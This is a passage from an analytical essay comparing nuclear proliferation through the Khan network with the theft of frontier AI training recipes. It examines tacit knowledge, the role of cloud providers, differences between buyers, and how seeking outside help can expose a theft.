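Montgomery (2005), in *Ringing in Proliferation*, argued that Khan's three customers hadn't significantly shortened their development times and that they lacked tacit knowledge. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued more broadly that if nuclear weapon design stopped and nobody trained a new generation of designers, building the weapons again would partly mean reinventing them.

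Some historical evidence supports this claim. MacKenzie and Spinardi recalled in The Independent that a colleague advised the physicist Edward Teller against joining Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bomb, because the job would be too easy. Los Alamos ended up needing several thousand staff. Dennis adds that Soviet spies obtained American plans, yet the Soviet Union took four years to build its copy, slightly longer than the original project took. The second American weapons laboratory, Livermore, had access to all of Los Alamos's written knowledge, but its first two tests failed.

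Neither of Dennis's examples isolates the effect of tacit knowledge, because the Soviet Union also had to build an entire nuclear industry and Livermore was trying new designs and materials.

Kemp thinks the technology is much less of an obstacle, at least for enrichment. His team studied 21 centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, according to MIT News' *3 Questions*. Kemp (2014) concludes in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* that nearly all states could build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s, even without foreign help. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that he counts 14 countries that acquired centrifuges with "only a minimum of technical and human resources". The technology had stayed much the same for decades while countries' own engineering had improved.

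Some of this disagreement arises because MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote about designing bombs, while Kemp wrote about enriching uranium. But Montgomery and Kemp do disagree about what held Khan's customers back. Kemp has the stronger evidence on enrichment, because so many countries managed it without drawing on anyone else's experience.

Still, copying may require more outside tacit knowledge than inventing does. Engineers who develop a simple machine learn why each part is the way it is, while those who copy a complicated one have to work this out afterwards or ask someone who knows. That would explain why Khan's customers struggled with a technology that other countries had developed alone, and why Pakistan took so long with the stolen plans.

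### Organisation and politics

Kemp told MIT News that the hard part today is knowing how to run a research and development programme, and that Libya's own institutions seem to have held it back. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer reaches a similar conclusion from archives and interviews with scientists and officials in Libya and Iraq. Her main explanation is state capacity, a government's ability to get complicated things done, according to *Unclear Physics*, the Wilson Center's summary of a seminar on her book.

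Braut-Hegghammer, quoted in Isegoria's *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* (2016), argues that Saddam and Gaddafi weakened their governments' institutions to keep power for themselves. This left nobody able to plan, carry out and review a difficult technical project, and leaders could be misled about its progress. The IAEA's findings fit this account. Libya changed the government bodies responsible for its nuclear programme several times between 1986 and 2003, and blamed these changes for the loss of its records.

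Priorities mattered too. Neither leader put the nuclear programme first, according to VCDNP, a disarmament research centre in Vienna, in its summary of a talk by Braut-Hegghammer. Montgomery thinks Libya may have wanted the programme partly as a bargaining chip.

Bad management can't be the whole explanation, because Pakistan's programme was also badly managed. Montgomery describes harmful competition between its uranium and plutonium projects and almost no oversight of Khan. But Pakistan had more trained people, a stronger motive and direct help from another government. With only two countries to compare and so many differences between them, nobody can say how much each difference contributed. The safest conclusion is that a lack of tacit knowledge delays a competent organisation but may defeat a weak one. Dennis makes nearly the same point, calling the lack of tacit knowledge a "show slower"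 rather than a show-stopper.

### What a stolen training recipe is worth

An AI developer's secrets are a realistic target for theft. In early 2026, a former Google engineer was found guilty of economic espionage and of stealing confidential AI technology for China, according to an Axios report quoted by Currier (2026). The verdict doesn't establish whether anyone managed to use what he took.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed public analysis of such thefts. Written for RAND, an American research organisation, it extends RAND's 2024 study of how to protect model weights, the trained numbers inside a model. Someone who steals weights can run the model straight away, while a stolen training method can be used for several generations of models, but only with enough chips, data and capable engineers. A thief without these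 could sell the method to someone who has them.

A complete recipe is also harder to steal than a file of weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that the same recipe can exist as code, as internal documents and as knowledge in its developers' heads. A thief who gets only the code, like Khan, has instructions but not the reasons for them. For example, a batch size might be essential for stable training or might just have suited the number of chips the developer owned, and a thief with half as many chips would need to know which.

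Brass-Gershovich and colleagues relied on published research and 20 experts, and chose not to estimate how much a particular theft would help. Their account of what a thief needs is plausible, but no one has tested it by following a real theft through to a finished model.

Delay is more expensive in AI than it was in enrichment. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite research showing that the computing needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that continues, a recipe that was the best available when stolen will need

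2^(t/8)

times as much computing as the best current method after t months. That is about 1.7 times as much after six months and eight times as much after two years. A thief who takes as long as Pakistan did will have a badly outdated recipe. But this matters only to a thief who wants to compete with the leaders. If the aim is a model with some fixed dangerous ability, an old recipe works as well as it ever did.

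### The recipe and the provider, layer by layer

Suppose a state-backed group has stolen most of a leading developer's code and internal documents, and can pay a cloud company for a managed cluster with engineers on call. The five layers of operating experience show what the group would still lack.

| Layer | What the recipe supplies | What the provider supplies | What the group still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
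| Building and hardware | Hardly anything | Nearly everything | Enough knowledge to recognise a bad provider |
| Network and cluster software | Settings that suited the victim's cluster | Scheduling, health checks and repairs | Tests of which settings still work |
| Training framework | Code for the victim's chips | Standard software and recovery tools | A version for its own chips, if they differ |
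| Decisions during a run | Settings, schedules and perhaps old logs | Little, unless its engineers have trained similar models | Judgement about unfamiliar problems |
| Organisation | Perhaps some written procedures | Staff on call for the provider's own systems | People with the authority and skill to change the run |

The provider helps most with the lower layers and the recipe with the upper ones, so they complement each other fairly well. A group with both would avoid many of Reka's and Imbue's early problems and much of the experimenting that TII did to design Falcon. It would still have gaps in three places.

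Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say a secret's value depends partly on its transferability, or how easily the method works on different hardware. A new learning-rate schedule should work on almost any chip, but code that controls how one chip moves data may be useless on another.

The Shenzhen team had open recipes written for Huawei's chips but still had to roughly triple the training speed. Without that work, a 60-day run would have taken nearly six months. A recipe stolen from a company that uses Google's or Nvidia's chips would probably need even more work. A Huawei engineer could help with the chip but wouldn't know what the stolen code was supposed to do, and the thief might not know either.

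**Data.** A recipe can describe how to collect and clean the training text without containing the text itself, which may be far larger. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat data preparation methods as secrets of this kind but count raw datasets separately. A cloud company can rent out the machines that filter the data, but it normally doesn't choose the sources or judge the results.

Small differences in filtering can matter. If a copy of TII's filter kept 12% of web documents instead of 10%, the dataset would be a fifth larger, and all the extra documents would be ones TII had rejected. A recipe's settings may also suit the original data better than the thief's version of that data.

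If a training run went wrong, stolen logs would be very useful, because the group could compare its loss with the victim's at each stage. If its loss were higher, the group would know that something was wrong, but not whether the cause was the data, a faulty chip or a mistake in adapting the code. The provider could test the chips, and the group would have to investigate the other possible causes.

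The group could practise on small models first, which is cheap and usually safe. Nuclear weapon designers had fewer chances to learn from mistakes. Dennis writes that American laboratories needed about ten years to turn an excellent physicist into a good weapon designer, and that only about 50 people had reached that level at the height of the Cold War. Learning to judge training runs should take much less time, though some faults appear only at full scale.

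Hiring someone who already has that judgement may be quicker than buying support. Early builders of the cyclotron, a machine for smashing atoms, often failed without someone from the Berkeley laboratory that had invented it, even though the laboratory had published many papers. Dennis describes how the physicist Merle Tuve hired a Berkeley graduate for this reason. TII did much the same when it worked with LightOn's staff. A thief's most useful recruit would be a former employee of the victim, who could explain the choices in the recipe as well as carry them out.

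Some of this knowledge will become easier to buy. Dennis cites PCR, a method for copying DNA that once worked only for technicians with "golden hands" and later became a machine any laboratory could order. Recovery from hardware failures is already becoming easier to buy, and AI agents may make fault-finding easier to buy too. Choosing data for a new kind of model will probably take longer to become a product, because the task keeps changing.

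### Three buyers with the same recipe

The same recipe and contract would help some groups much more than others. The table uses invented numbers to apply the earlier formula for bought experience to three buyers. The provider has done 50 comparable runs, and θ rises with the buyer's own experience because of absorptive capacity. Costs are relative to a first run without help and don't include any benefit from the recipe.

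| Buyer | Runs of its own | θ | Cost without help | Cost with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 1 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Competent national laboratory | 5 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Experienced AI developer | 20 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.32 |

The novice saves the largest share, about a third, but even with help it spends more than the national laboratory does without help. The formula also understates the novice's disadvantage, because it assumes that every buyer eventually finishes a useful model.

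A novice here is a government agency or company with money but no team that has trained a large model. It would resemble Libya in 1997, which had bought machines it could hardly use. A good cloud provider would give the novice a working cluster, which is more than Khan's network gave Libya. The novice could probably train a small model with standard software. But when following the stolen recipe, it couldn't easily tell a missing file from a deliberate choice, or a bad result from a normal one. It would gain more from stolen weights, which it could use without a training run.

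A competent national laboratory probably gains the most from having both the recipe and bought help, because it has the engineers to use a recipe but hasn't done the years of experiments behind it. The Swiss supercomputing centre behind Apertus is a good example of such a laboratory's abilities, though not of its intentions. The centre's staff could diagnose difficult faults and make good use of vendors' help, but a leading developer's recipe might have saved the Apertus researchers from choosing the wrong learning rate.

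An experienced developer would gain more from the ideas in a stolen recipe than from a provider's help. It could test one promising technique in its own system within days, without copying the whole recipe. In the table, bought help cuts its cost by only about 16%, so it might not buy any. Its theft would be the hardest to detect because it wouldn't have to change its clusters or suppliers.

China's leading AI companies belong in this last group. Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee that they could obtain American algorithmic secrets through intrusions and insiders, but that their engineers are innovative and it would be a mistake to assume that Chinese progress rests only on theft. A state-backed thief in China would therefore have more domestic experts to call on than Libya or Pakistan had.

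### How asking for help can expose a theft

If a thief buys help with stolen code, the supplier's engineers might realise where the code came from. The supplier could then end the contract, tell the victim or report the thief to its government.

Each request for help adds to the risk. If every request has an independent chance p of exposing the theft, the chance of exposure after n requests is

1 − (1 − p)^n

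If p is 1%, an invented figure, the chance is about 39% after 50 requests and 63% after 100. A long run can easily produce that many problems, though most, such as a broken cable, wouldn't require a supplier to see the recipe. But advice on a loss spike may require a detailed description of the model.

Most engineers wouldn't recognise another company's secret methods, because they have never seen them. The engineers most likely to recognise them have worked for the victim or provided it with support. Their experience would also be the most useful to the thief, who therefore has to weigh the quality of the advice against the risk that the adviser will recognise the stolen methods.

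A buyer could hide its training recipe by renting bare machines and solving its own problems, but then it would lose most of the help. It could also ask about a simplified example, which works for some software bugs but not for a problem that appears only in the full training run. These precautions hurt a novice the most, because it has more questions and is less able to separate the harmless part of a problem from the part that reveals the recipe.

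Sharing a supplier helped expose Khan's customers. Centrifuge parts and plans were distinctive enough to link Pakistan, Iran and Libya, according to The Christian Science Monitor. Montgomery writes that American and British intelligence knew by 2000 that Khan was shipping technology to Libya. By 2003 they had infiltrated the network thoroughly enough to follow parts from the factory to the ship BBC China, which the authorities intercepted. Exposing the network also revealed parts of its customers' programmes, and knowing the equipment helped other countries sabotage Iran's enrichment. Montgomery concludes that the spread of this technology ultimately slowed proliferation.

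Using a supplier in the thief's own country removes most of this danger. The supplier's engineers answer to the same government, which can vet them and order them to keep quiet, and which may have organised the theft. The supplier also has no reason to warn a foreign victim. The group can therefore show the supplier's engineers the whole recipe, so θ could be higher than with a more experienced foreign supplier that sees only fragments. China's on-site help to Pakistan suggests a friendly foreign government can play a similar role.

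Some risk remains, because a foreign intelligence service can recruit a domestic engineer too, and everyone who sees the recipe might leak it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend that AI companies divide up their secrets so that few people know all of them. A thief could do the same, but its engineers would then find it harder to work out why a training run was failing.

Domestic help may also be less experienced. A Chinese group could avoid exposure by turning to Huawei, but it might have to rewrite the recipe for Huawei's chips. LongCat-2.0 suggests that very large runs on Chinese chips are now possible. A Chinese cloud company with Nvidia chips already in the country could also keep the work secret, and the group wouldn't have to rewrite the recipe. The American rules on renting chips abroad wouldn't cut off Huawei or the cloud company, though limits on chip sales could keep the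 cloud company small.

Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, argues that export controls and similar tools can delay the spread of AI but may not contain it permanently. The threat of exposure probably has a similar effect. It puts much more pressure on a country that has to buy help abroad, as Libya did, than on one with experienced suppliers at home.
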